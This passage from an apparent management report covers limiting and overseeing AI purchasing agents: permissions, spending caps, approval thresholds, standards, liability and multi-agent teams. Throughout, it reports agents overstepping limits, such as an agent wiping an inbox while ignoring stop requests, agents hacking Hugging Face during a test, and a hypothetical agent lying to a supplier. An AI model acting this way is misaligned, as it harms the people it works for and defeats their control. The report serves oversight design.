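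Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives similar advice about OpenClaw, the agent that emptied Summer Yue's inbox, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It says companies should build human approval into the system where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) extend the idea to whole applications in *Agent-Native Applications*. Developers would declare a "behavioral envelope", the full range of permitted behavior, and separate software would check the agents' actions against it, so that enforcement would not depend on an agent's self-restraint. Their prototype demonstrates some of the mechanisms.

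Software can enforce a limit only if it can detect when the agent breaks it. South and colleagues distinguish resource scoping, which limits the files, accounts and tools an agent can use, from task scoping, which limits what it may do with them. Resources are easy to list and block, but tasks often aren't. In the distributor's mandate, software can check the amount of an order, the supplier, the type of goods and the end date. It can partly enforce the ban on splitting orders by adding up those placed with the same supplier. It can't detect whether the agent has lied to a supplier, so that rule has to remain a written instruction.

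The director should also write down the limits that software enforces. An agent that doesn't know about the $5,000 limit will discover it when it gets blocked in the middle of a job, and obstacles were among the pressures that led agents to overstep in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

### The main limits and what they cost

The agent should have its own account instead of borrowing an employee's. An agent that uses an employee's credentials can inherit powers that the employee needs and it doesn't, as the coding agent Kiro did at Amazon. Separate credentials prevent this and make it possible to tell from the records whether the agent or a person placed an order. The drawback is mostly extra administration, since someone has to create an account in every system the agent uses and remember to close them all later.

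The next limit is least privilege, the security practice of giving an account only the access its work requires. The purchasing agent needs to read warehouse records to know what is running low, but it doesn't need to change them. Least privilege would have protected PocketOS, where the agent found a key that could delete the live database. It is hardest to apply to agents that operate a computer and browser directly, because, as IMDA points out, they can do anything a person can do with the same equipment. A tool that only places orders is much easier to restrict. Setting permissions takes time, and ones that are too narrow will stop legitimate work whenever the job changes.

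Spending caps limit the cost of a mistake without anyone having to predict it. A $5,000 cap on each order is not enough, because an agent that placed one mistaken order a minute could still use up the mandate's $500,000 monthly budget in 100 minutes. If wrong orders cost the company a fifth of their value in returns and waste, it would lose $100,000. Adding a daily cap of $40,000 would reduce the loss to $16,000 if staff noticed the problem within two days. The agent spends just under $24,000 on an average working day, so the daily cap would seldom delay ordinary business.

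Caps on totals require software that records earlier actions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents that tracks each session's history and budget and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. A similar check would have caught the two $3,600 orders.

The agent should also try reversible actions first, such as placing a month's trial order before moving all the company's business to a new supplier. This prevents permanent harm, but suppliers often charge for flexibility. Suppose a supplier offers an extra 1% off a $5,000 order if the company gives up the right to cancel. Keeping that right costs $50. If there is a 2.5% chance that the order is wrong, and a wrong order would lose the company $1,000, the right is worth at most $25 on average, so the director should let the agent take the discount. Reversibility is worth paying for when mistakes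 would be large or hard to estimate.

Human approval doesn't make an irreversible action reversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on what the tool does and how hard the action would be to undo in practice. Approval gives someone a chance to prevent a mistake, and it works best for actions that the mandate names because, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns, an agent may not reliably recognize which of its actions are consequential. The software should hold each named action until a person approves it from an account the agent can't use.

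Each approval costs time, so the director can set the threshold as she did for escalation, by comparing the cost of a check with the average loss it prevents:

threshold = cost of a check / (chance of a wrong order × share of its value lost × share of errors the checker catches)

In an invented example, a ten-minute check costs $20, an order has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, a wrong order loses a fifth of its value, and the checker catches 80% of errors. The threshold above which a check is worth its cost is then $20 / (0.025 × 0.2 × 0.8), or $5,000. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people grant requests without reading them. If fatigue cuts the share of errors caught to 40%, the threshold doubles to $10,000, and checks on orders between $5,000 and $10,000 cost more than they save.

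An expiry date keeps an agent's authority from outlasting its purpose. The agent's credentials should stop working when the mandate ends, because otherwise the organization is relying on the agent to notice the date and stop. If someone forgets to renew the authority, orders could stop in a busy week, so a named employee should receive a warning well before it expires.

Finally, the company needs a reliable way to stop the agent. Yue's messages to her agent were requests that it could ignore or never receive. A reliable stop cuts off the agent's credentials and access to payment without relying on the agent to comply. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes the power to revoke a mandate from the power to shut an agent down, and notes that a customer may hold one while a vendor holds the other. The distributor should therefore be able to cut off the agent's access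 at any hour without the vendor's help.

Revocation can also fail when an agent has authority from more than one source. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent authorization remains valid. That is sensible when two departments share an agent, but a director who cancels only her own authorization might wrongly think she has stopped it. Stopping an agent also leaves some work unfinished, so purchasing staff would need a list of open orders and be ready to take over.

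### Proposals for scoping authority

Researchers and governments have proposed several ways to decide which limits an agent should have. South and colleagues focus on proving to outsiders what an agent may do. They would extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let someone give a calendar app access to an airline booking without sharing a password. The user would sign a digital "delegation token" linked to the identities of the user and the agent. The token would state the scope of the agent's authority and when that authority expires, and could include an address where anyone can check whether the user has revoked it. A supplier's website could then confirm that the distributor's agent represents the distributor and has authority to order tape.

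South and colleagues suggest that a user describe the limits in ordinary language and that a language model translate them into formal rules, which the user would then correct and approve. In their example, a user gives an agent access to folders about one project but not to financial folders, and the model identifies the folders in each group. This would help a managing director who can't write access rules, provided she can read them well enough to spot an error. South and colleagues left the accuracy of such translations to future work.

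*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes limits in terms of the user's role, with different means of control at each level. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant can give feedback but may have no way to take over, and an approver deals only with blocked or consequential steps. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise change what the agent does. On this scale, the distributor's director is mostly an approver.

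The same essay proposes that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given setting. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first give it a set of tasks with no help, then add more human involvement each round until it succeeded. This test measures how much help the agent needs, but a company needs to know how much supervision the work deserves. An agent that succeeded alone would get the highest rating even if the work deserved close supervision. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the essay's levels, and *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* adapts them.

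The most complete document for a company to copy is the "delegation contract" that information systems researcher Jonny Holmström describes in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (2026). It is an internal record of authority, not a legal agreement. It covers the agent's purpose, its permissions, the evidence it needs before acting, when it must escalate, its level of autonomy and when managers must reapprove it. At the lowest of three levels of autonomy, the agent only advises. At the middle level, it acts when specified checks pass, and at the highest, it completes a defined class of routine work without prior approval.

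Holmström mainly argues that being able to do something doesn't give an agent the authority to do it, and that companies often hand over authority without noticing. Suppose an agent in a billing department drafts replies for an employee to send. If someone then adds a one-click "send" button, or lets the agent close routine cases, its drafts become the company's commitments. Holmström would therefore have companies decide separately whether an agent may read records, draft, send messages, change records, approve exceptions and commit money. Doing one of these well is weak evidence that the agent can be trusted with the next, even when both happen on the same screen. An agent that answers invoice questions well might still mishandle a customer who says she can't pay. The argument is convincing, but Holmström illustrates the contract with this billing example and has not tested whether companies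 that use the contract make fewer mistakes.

Limits that depend on approval also need enough reviewers, and Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates how many. Suppose an agent gets a certain share of its work right unaided, and reviewers catch and correct some of the errors in whatever they check. To reach a required level of quality, they must check at least this share of the work:

share to check = (required quality − unaided quality) / ((1 − unaided quality) × share of errors caught)

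In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, the company needs 80%, and reviewers catch 65% of errors, so they must check at least 85% of the work. Suppose the distributor wants 95% of decisions to be right and a new agent gets 90% right unaided. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, they must check 62.5% of its work, or 125 of its 200 weekly decisions. Even at ten minutes each, those checks take more than 20 hours, and the mandate allows four. Four hours covers 24 checks, which is enough only if the agent is right about 94.5% of the time before review.

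Azevedo also shows how reviewers can hide an agent's weakness, a problem he calls masking. If an agent is right 66.7% of the time and reviewers correct 70% of its errors, 90% of the finished work is right. A manager who looks only at finished work will trust the agent too much, so decisions about its authority should be based on how accurate its work is before reviewers correct it.

Azevedo's method for distributing limited oversight is harder to apply. It gives the most oversight to tasks where the agent is right about 75% of the time, because below that level too much work needs redoing and above it reviewers find few errors. But the basic formula ignores how serious an error would be, so a director who followed it literally could check the purchase of a roll of tape more closely than that of a brake part. Azevedo tested the theory on simulations and one partly real workflow that he reconstructed.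 The other proposals have had less testing, but these tests provide little evidence about people checking purchases.

IMDA reports that Dayos, a business automation firm in Singapore, scored every type of IT request before replacing its internal help system with an AI agent. The scores were based on how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

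| Share of requests at Dayos | Examples | The agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts without an engineer; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| 30% | Corrections to accounts and to links between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | None |

Dayos saved $121,000 a year in license fees, but the case study gives no error rate for any of the three groups. It also describes everything in the first group as reversible, which seems overstated. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but the recipient will still know whatever they read in the two weeks before the audit.

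Dayos divides work in line with a principle of human oversight that governments and AI developers now widely share. People should make decisions at set points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, because they can't usefully approve every step of a long job. IMDA adds that companies should regularly audit whether this oversight still works.

| Proposal | What the company writes down | Who enforces it | Evidence so far |
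|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | The agent's identity, scope and expiry date, in a signed token | The websites and services the agent uses | A technical design with no reported trial |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The user's role at each stage of the work | The developer, with certificates from an independent body | Others have adopted the levels, but nobody has shown that they reduce harm |
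| Holmström | Permitted and forbidden actions, evidence, escalation and reapproval | Managers, through account permissions | One illustrative example |
| Azevedo | Required quality, the agent's unaided record and reviewers' capacity | Whoever assigns the reviewers | Simulations and one reconstructed workflow |
| IMDA | A risk assessment, access limits and points for approval | The company that uses the agent | Case studies without a comparison group |
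| Human-oversight principle | The points at which a person must decide | The developer builds the pauses; the company chooses where they go | In wide use, though approval fatigue weakens it |

These proposals are mostly compatible. A company could use Holmström's contract to decide on the limits, account permissions or tokens to enforce them, and Azevedo's formula to check that it has enough reviewers. The certificate is the least useful proposal for a small distributor today, because no independent body yet issues one in the form its inventors proposed.

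### Standards in preparation

Official standards would save companies from designing all this themselves, but the main American effort is at an early stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, started its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). That month Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a draft concept paper for NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, about a possible project on agents' identities and permissions. NIST asked the public which standards companies already use, and how companies identify agents, authorize them and prove afterwards what the agents did.

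The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which summarizes a November 10 conference session on the feedback and NIST's next steps. NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI. In October, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the versions for single agents and for groups of agents as proposals. The title uses "super intelligence" because a September executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with that term. A company that delegates a goal now can't wait for these standards, but if it builds on widely used protocols such as OAuth, it will probably have less to change when they arrive.

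### Whether limits turn the goal back into tasks

One objection to these limits is that if the agent must ask before doing anything important, the director is making the decisions again, only more slowly. Suppose she lowered the approval threshold to $500 and 140 of the agent's 200 weekly decisions exceeded it. She would spend more than 23 hours a week on approvals. By the earlier formula, checking a $500 order would cost $20 and prevent an average loss of $2.

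Authority has two dimensions, and a company can set them separately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes an agent's freedom to act without its user from the range of things its tools let it do. An agent with only a calculator could run all day unsupervised and do little harm. IMDA draws nearly the same distinction. The distributor can therefore let the agent choose its means freely, including which suppliers to press, when to order, which purchases to combine and which quotes to compare, and require approval only when a choice would commit the company for a long time or cost a lot to reverse. Luo and Leon-Garcia likewise intend their envelope to constrain an agent's behavior without reducing it to a fixed workflow.

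This reply is right for most of the distributor's standard supplies, because the company reorders them every month and can change its mind. It would be much weaker if most of the possible savings came from long contracts, because the agent could then do little by itself except collect offers, and the director would have delegated research instead of a goal. Before setting limits, she should estimate how much of the saving depends on commitments that are hard to undo. If most of it does, she should either accept more risk or admit that she is delegating a task.

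Reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible change. The agent might move a few more orders away from Northside Paper each month. The company could reverse any single move, but after a year Northside might have given its delivery slots to another customer, even though the agent never formally dropped it. Limits on reversible actions therefore need to cover their cumulative effect as well as each step.

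Even a crude limit can be useful, as the cap in the earlier bargaining model was. The director doesn't need a perfect threshold, but she should avoid one so low that the agent asks her more questions than she can answer properly.

### A table of authority for the purchasing agent

The table below turns the invented mandate into limits that software can enforce where possible. It adds a few that the mandate left out, including the daily cap and a limit on moving orders away from a supplier. Another limit prevents the agent from approving payment for its own orders. This matters because the agent used to match invoices, and letting the same account place orders and approve payment for them removes an ordinary protection against error and fraud.

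| Action in the invented company | Authority | How the company enforces it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request quotes and negotiate prices for standard supplies | Alone, with no dollar limit | Software adds a notice to each email that only a numbered order binds the company | Asking for a price commits the company to nothing |
| Order standard supplies from an existing supplier | Alone, up to $5,000 per supplier per day, $40,000 a day in total and $500,000 a month | Ordering software adds up the agent's orders | Checking smaller orders costs more than it saves, and the totals contain repeated mistakes |
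| Move orders between existing suppliers | Alone, unless a supplier's monthly orders would fall more than 25% below last year's | Ordering software compares the totals | The company can move the orders back next month |
| Order more than $5,000 from one supplier in a day | With approval | Software holds the order until the director releases it | A ten-minute check pays for itself |
| Buy from a new supplier | With approval, at any amount | The agent can't add suppliers to the approved list | A low price is no evidence of honesty or reliability |
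| Drop a supplier, or cut its monthly orders by more than 25% | With approval, at any amount | Software holds orders that would break the limit | The supplier may not offer the same terms again |
| Agree to anything that lasts more than three months or carries a cancellation fee | With approval, at any amount | Only the director's account can sign contracts | The company's needs may change |
| Do anything else that would cost more than $1,000 to undo | With approval | Written rule only | Nobody can list every case |
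| Accept a bid for custom packaging | Never; it may collect bids and recommend one | Software blocks these orders | The director plans to change the packaging |
| Buy or seek quotes for forklift brake parts | Never, at any amount | Software blocks the orders; a written rule covers quotes | A bad part could injure someone |
| Approve payment for its own orders, or change bank details, warehouse records or its own limits | Never | Its account has no access | Whoever places orders should not control the checks on them |
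| Tell a supplier anything false or show it another supplier's prices | Never | Written rule only | The company can't take the information back |

The agent could still get around the limits in the table by placing half an order today and half tomorrow. A weekly total for each supplier would catch that, but it would also hold up many ordinary reorders, so the director is relying on the written ban for those cases. If the limits produce 20 requests for approval a week, they will take three hours and 20 minutes of the four hours the mandate allows. That would cost $20,800 a year, or about 9% of the $240,000 the agent is expected to save. If Dayos's proportions applied here, 30% of decisions would need approval, and the requests would take ten hours a week.

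Before the agent starts, someone should use the agent's account to try to break the limits, as IMDA advises. They could try to order $5,001 of tape, place two $3,000 orders with one supplier on the same day, and buy a brake part. They should also use the stop while an order is in progress and see whether the order still goes out. The company should repeat these tests whenever it changes the ordering software, since an update can remove a limit without anyone noticing.

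## Assigning responsibility

Some of the rules in the purchasing agent's mandate exist only in writing, so even well-tested limits won't prevent every bad act. Suppose the distributor's agent falsely tells Northside Paper that a rival has offered the same goods for 4% less. Northside matches the price on $150,000 of orders, and the $6,000 saving counts toward the agent's target. In the autumn Northside learns the truth, demands its money back and gives the distributor's delivery slots to another customer. Everyone involved has a reasonable defense.

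| In the invented case | Contribution | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Managing director | Set the savings target | She banned false statements to suppliers in writing |
| IT manager | Approved the software and opened its email account | He had no say in the target |
| Purchasing clerk | Received copies of the agent's emails | Nobody asked her to read them |
| Vendor | Supplied the model | It knew nothing about Northside or the target |

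A wrongly paid invoice would be easy to trace to the written procedure or the software, but no one involved here decided to lie to Northside.

### How blame gets lost or misplaced

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge individuals by what they contributed and by whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them, though ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have found out. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known or controlled little, and blaming the whole organization, because that excuses each member. By Thompson's standard, the director's written ban counts in her favor, but she is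 open to criticism if she knew that nobody was checking for lies.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people hold a machine's operator responsible because the operator can know what it will do and control it. Once a machine's behavior depends on what it has learned, neither its maker nor its operator can predict it well enough, so Matthias thought it unfair to blame either of them.

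The main question is whether a person must have controlled the harmful act itself or only the decision to take the risk. An employer can't predict everything a human buyer will say either, yet the law generally makes employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The distributor's director wrote a clause about bluffing, so she did foresee that an agent with a savings target might do it. The second, broader standard also seems fairer in business, because the company keeps the savings when the agent's choices turn out well. But it is more useful for deciding who should pay than for deciding who deserves blame. If the director took every reasonable precaution, the company may owe Northside $6,000 even though nobody behaved badly. A company can decide in advance who will pay, investigate and make repairs without deciding who would deserve blame.

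Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes people who absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organization behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off and the pilots mishandled the plane. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors and gave less weight to the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

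In the invented case, reprimanding the clerk would not change the agent, the target or the email account. She is the obvious person to hold responsible because she was closest to the act and the lie was in her inbox.

### What the law settles

In an early test of whether a company can blame its software, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible in 2024 for what its chatbot had told a customer. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt in 2022 that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required him to ask before the flight. *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a state bill, recounts that the airline argued the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered Air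 Canada to pay $812.02. The tribunal handles small claims and its rulings don't bind other courts, and the chatbot had only given information. But the committee knew of no defendant who had used such a defense successfully.

California law bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025). The law took effect in January 2026. Defendants may still dispute whether the AI caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it, and may argue that someone else was partly at fault. The legislature added wording to protect such evidence after business groups worried that the bill would exclude it. Plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their case.

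If Northside sued in California, the distributor couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent made up the rival offer on its own. It could still argue that Northside would have cut its price anyway, or that the vendor knew the model tended to bluff and didn't disclose it. Northside would probably need to show that the distributor had been careless, for example by giving an untested agent a savings target and an email account.

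Federal regulators have also been pressing companies to accept responsibility. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. On September 25, 2026, he criticized companies for describing agents as if they were people, which he considers a way to escape liability. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, also quotes his remark that "audit trails tell the real story", and concludes that companies will need tamper-proof logs showing who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the company enforced.

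The requirement to keep logs is Zweifel-Keegan's interpretation, not an FTC rule, though logs would help a company in almost any dispute. Ferguson's comparison with a tool also fits tasks better than open-ended goals. The director told her agent to save money, but also not to lie. Ferguson's immediate concern was AI developers. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes an inquiry into the companies that build agents, not the businesses that buy them.

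The incident behind that inquiry shows why criminal law is hard to apply to agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that anyone who replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would have something like an indictment with a confession attached. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires intent. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to hack anyone. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a "rogue" agent may be pursuing its assigned goal by methods it wasn't authorized to use.

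Lawyers disagree about how much this protects companies. Leonard Bailey, who once led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not use the current hacking law to bring a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy lawyer, thinks that after several incidents a company can no longer say it didn't know what its agents might do. Each incident will strengthen that argument, but knowing that agents sometimes break into systems is different from knowing that one is about to enter a particular system. Northside could face a similar difficulty, because fraud generally requires that someone knew a statement was false, and no employee of the distributor did.

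In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu (2026) reports that Ohm suggested claims based on negligence, product liability or deceptive practices as alternatives. Ohm also asked Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. American law doesn't yet settle whether a model's developer or its business customer should take the blame, writes Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. A Senate bill would make developers liable if they don't take reasonable steps to limit their models' ability to hack. A draft House bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Josh Hawley, a sponsor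 of the Senate bill, is at odds with much of his party and the White House in calling for new AI rules. A business that uses agents shouldn't wait for either bill to define its duties.

In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a maker can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. This includes defects introduced by the maker's own later updates. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, excluding property and data used purely for business. Northside therefore could not use the directive to recover its $6,000.

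A company that delegates a goal should therefore expect outsiders to bring their complaints to it first. It may recover some of the cost from the vendor if the contract allows, which is the purpose of the $10,000 warranty in the earlier hypothetical example. The law provides much less guidance on who inside the company should be responsible, but a manager can arrange that.

### When a team of agents shares the goal

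An agent with a broad goal may delegate parts of it to other agents, which adds many more participants to the work. At the Senate hearing, Chris Painter of the research group METR testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in its cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine the same problem at home. A man lets an agent speed up his internet connection, and it makes 17 copies of itself and enlists agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI asks why his house has been using a defense contractor's network. By then, some of the agents involved no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues want the law to connect every act by an AI to a human. They propose a new kind of corporation, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people,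 with a digital certificate on each of its actions.

The distributor needs a separate account for each agent and a log of which agent started which. It doesn't need a new legal entity, because the company already exists and can be sued. Arbel and colleagues also want the law to punish AI systems directly, by taking resources they need for their goals. That could revive Air Canada's argument in a new form unless the human owners remain liable too, and the proposal would hold owners responsible only where they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

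*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that any group with a goal must solve the same basic problems of organizing, whether its members are people or software. The failures in an existing catalog, based on 1,642 records of multi-agent runs, match those problems almost perfectly. The paper leaves open whether remedies for human organizations will work on agents, and the match doesn't prove that they will.

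In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested several such remedies. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between them.

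Either one agent did the whole job, or a project manager divided it among eight coders that all ran on the same model. The researchers ran most arrangements about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the other two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A company can't infer how a team will behave from how the same model behaves alone, or even from how a team behaved on a different job.

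Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, an idea from psychology. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, 85% of people who believed that only they could hear someone having a seizure went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could also hear it. The AI coders likewise kept to their own pieces of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program or notice that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. The table shows how much various arrangements improved on the ordinary team, and how much of each gain those three behaviors explain.

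| Arrangement in the sepsis task | Gain in share of cases caught, in percentage points | Share of gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (possibly chance) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the coders, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and had authority to change any file. In the document, the project manager set out what safety required. The document alone helped inconsistently, apparently by making each coder more cautious rather than by getting anyone to test the whole program. Having both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement in both programming tasks.

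Several sensible-sounding remedies failed to close the gap. Reviews by other coders, special reviewers or the project manager didn't close it, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. This is a difficulty for the argument in *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) that teams of agents should rely on separated roles and adversarial review, although the reviewers in these tests were cooperative. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't work either. Nor did requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager, which would decide what to do. The project manager could read the files but not edit them, and it depended on reports from coders that seldom tested the finished program.

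The evidence is limited. An AI model with access to each run's outcome judged the agents' behavior from their transcripts. In the news task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, and all the models were Anthropic's. Still, the results are in tension with the advice to keep agents strictly within their mandates, because a coding agent that ignores a fault in someone else's file is following that advice. The purchasing agent shouldn't fix a problem in the warehouse's records, but some person or agent must be responsible for finding it.

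Agents in the same company may also work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent, using 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Even though their agents could message each other, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at all in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen, though the larger teams also faced different scenarios.

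Teams of agents sometimes failed even when one agent had all the relevant information. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments for patients in a full calendar. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams failed to book some patients in time. In 80% of those failures, one agent had all the relevant facts by the end.

Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved results for teams of every size that shared the computing budget. In the clinic, clear instructions alone raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. Agents had to book a same-day visit instead of offering an alternative, act on information from any caller, and make the booking before ending the call. But when agents placed group orders and made bookings, a lead made almost no difference, because it could make the final decision without having seen what the others wanted.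 Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 attempts with only a lead allowed to check out, and 47% succeeded, compared with 46% when they changed nothing. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded.

### When a named owner helps

When accountability is spread across many parties, companies usually name one owner. The experiments offer some support for this, since groups with a lead who had real authority often did better than groups that shared responsibility. But those leads were AI agents, and a human owner has less time and can't read every file.

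A named owner helps if she can find out about a problem and has the power to act on it. Thompson and Matthias both tie responsibility to knowledge and control, and someone who has neither is a moral crumple zone, whatever her title. Suppose the distributor had named the clerk as owner, while only the director could set the target and only the IT manager could stop the agent. The company could have given Northside a name, but the clerk could have done nothing to prevent the lie except complain.

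Seniority alone doesn't make someone a suitable owner for an agent. A chief executive who owns 40 agents has the necessary power but may not know what any of them did last week. Other warning signs are that the owner learned of the appointment after the agent started work, needs permission to stop the agent, or has left the company without a successor.

The owner's powers should match her responsibilities. She needs to be able to stop the agent at once, tighten its limits, rewrite its mandate and, though this is easy to forget, lower its target. If the board insists on a savings target that the agent can reach only by bluffing, the board should share the responsibility, and the owner should have the right to record her objection.

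The director also needs time to review the agent's decisions. In the invented company, the 20 approvals a week take three hours and 20 minutes of the four hours the mandate allows. That leaves 40 minutes for the agent's other 180 decisions, or about 13 seconds each. She can answer for the mandate, the limits and her choice of what to check, but she can't fairly answer for each of those 180 decisions as if she had made it.

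Records should show the mandate in force at the time, what the agent read and did, which actions the software blocked, who approved what, and what the approver saw. If a supplier's cancellation fee appeared on page 30 of an attachment and the approval screen displayed only the price, a record showing only that the approver clicked would make her look more responsible than she was.

Ownership can also make people too cautious. Suppose an order would save $100 but has a 1% chance of a $3,000 loss. It would gain the company $70 on average, but an owner who is blamed for losses and gets no credit for savings will refuse it. The company should judge her by what she knew and did at the time, and count her good decisions as well as her bad ones.

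The person who owns an agent's work is not necessarily to blame for every failure. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to divide responsibility when a client instructs a wealth manager, who then instructs an AI. The client may leave something out, the manager may pass it on wrongly, or the AI may not follow its instructions. In the paper's simulations, the AI followed its instructions faithfully but still broke limits on ready cash because nobody had told it about the client's debts. The simulations involved no real clients, but the distinction is easy to apply here. If the warehouse never told the director that a product needs special wrapping, the warehouse should answer for the omission. If she knew and left it out of the mandate, she should. The lie to Northside is the third kind of failure,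 because the agent broke a ban that was in the mandate.

### Roles in the purchasing example

The invented mandate already names the managing director as owner. The table gives her a deputy and assigns the other parts of the job to people who can do them.

| Role in the invented company | Answers for | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Managing director, the named owner | The target, mandate and limits, and whether the agent keeps running | Power to change or stop anything; a weekly record of orders, approvals and blocked actions |
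| Senior buyer, her deputy | Approvals and emergencies while she is away | Power to stop the agent, but not to restart it or loosen a limit |
| IT manager | Accounts that match the table of authority, a working stop, and logs that the agent can't edit | Notice from the vendor before it updates the model |
| Head of finance | The calculation of savings, and payments to suppliers | Invoices, and the cost of late deliveries |
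| Warehouse manager | Accurate delivery records, and prompt reports of late or faulty goods | The right to take a problem straight to the director |
| Vendor | Whatever the contract promises, including help with investigations | The relevant part of the log after an incident |

The purchasing clerk has no role in the table. If the director wants the clerk to check the agent's emails, the director should give her time to read them and the power to pause a negotiation. Otherwise, the director should take her off the copy list, because copying her on emails she has no time to read exposes her to blame without protecting the company.

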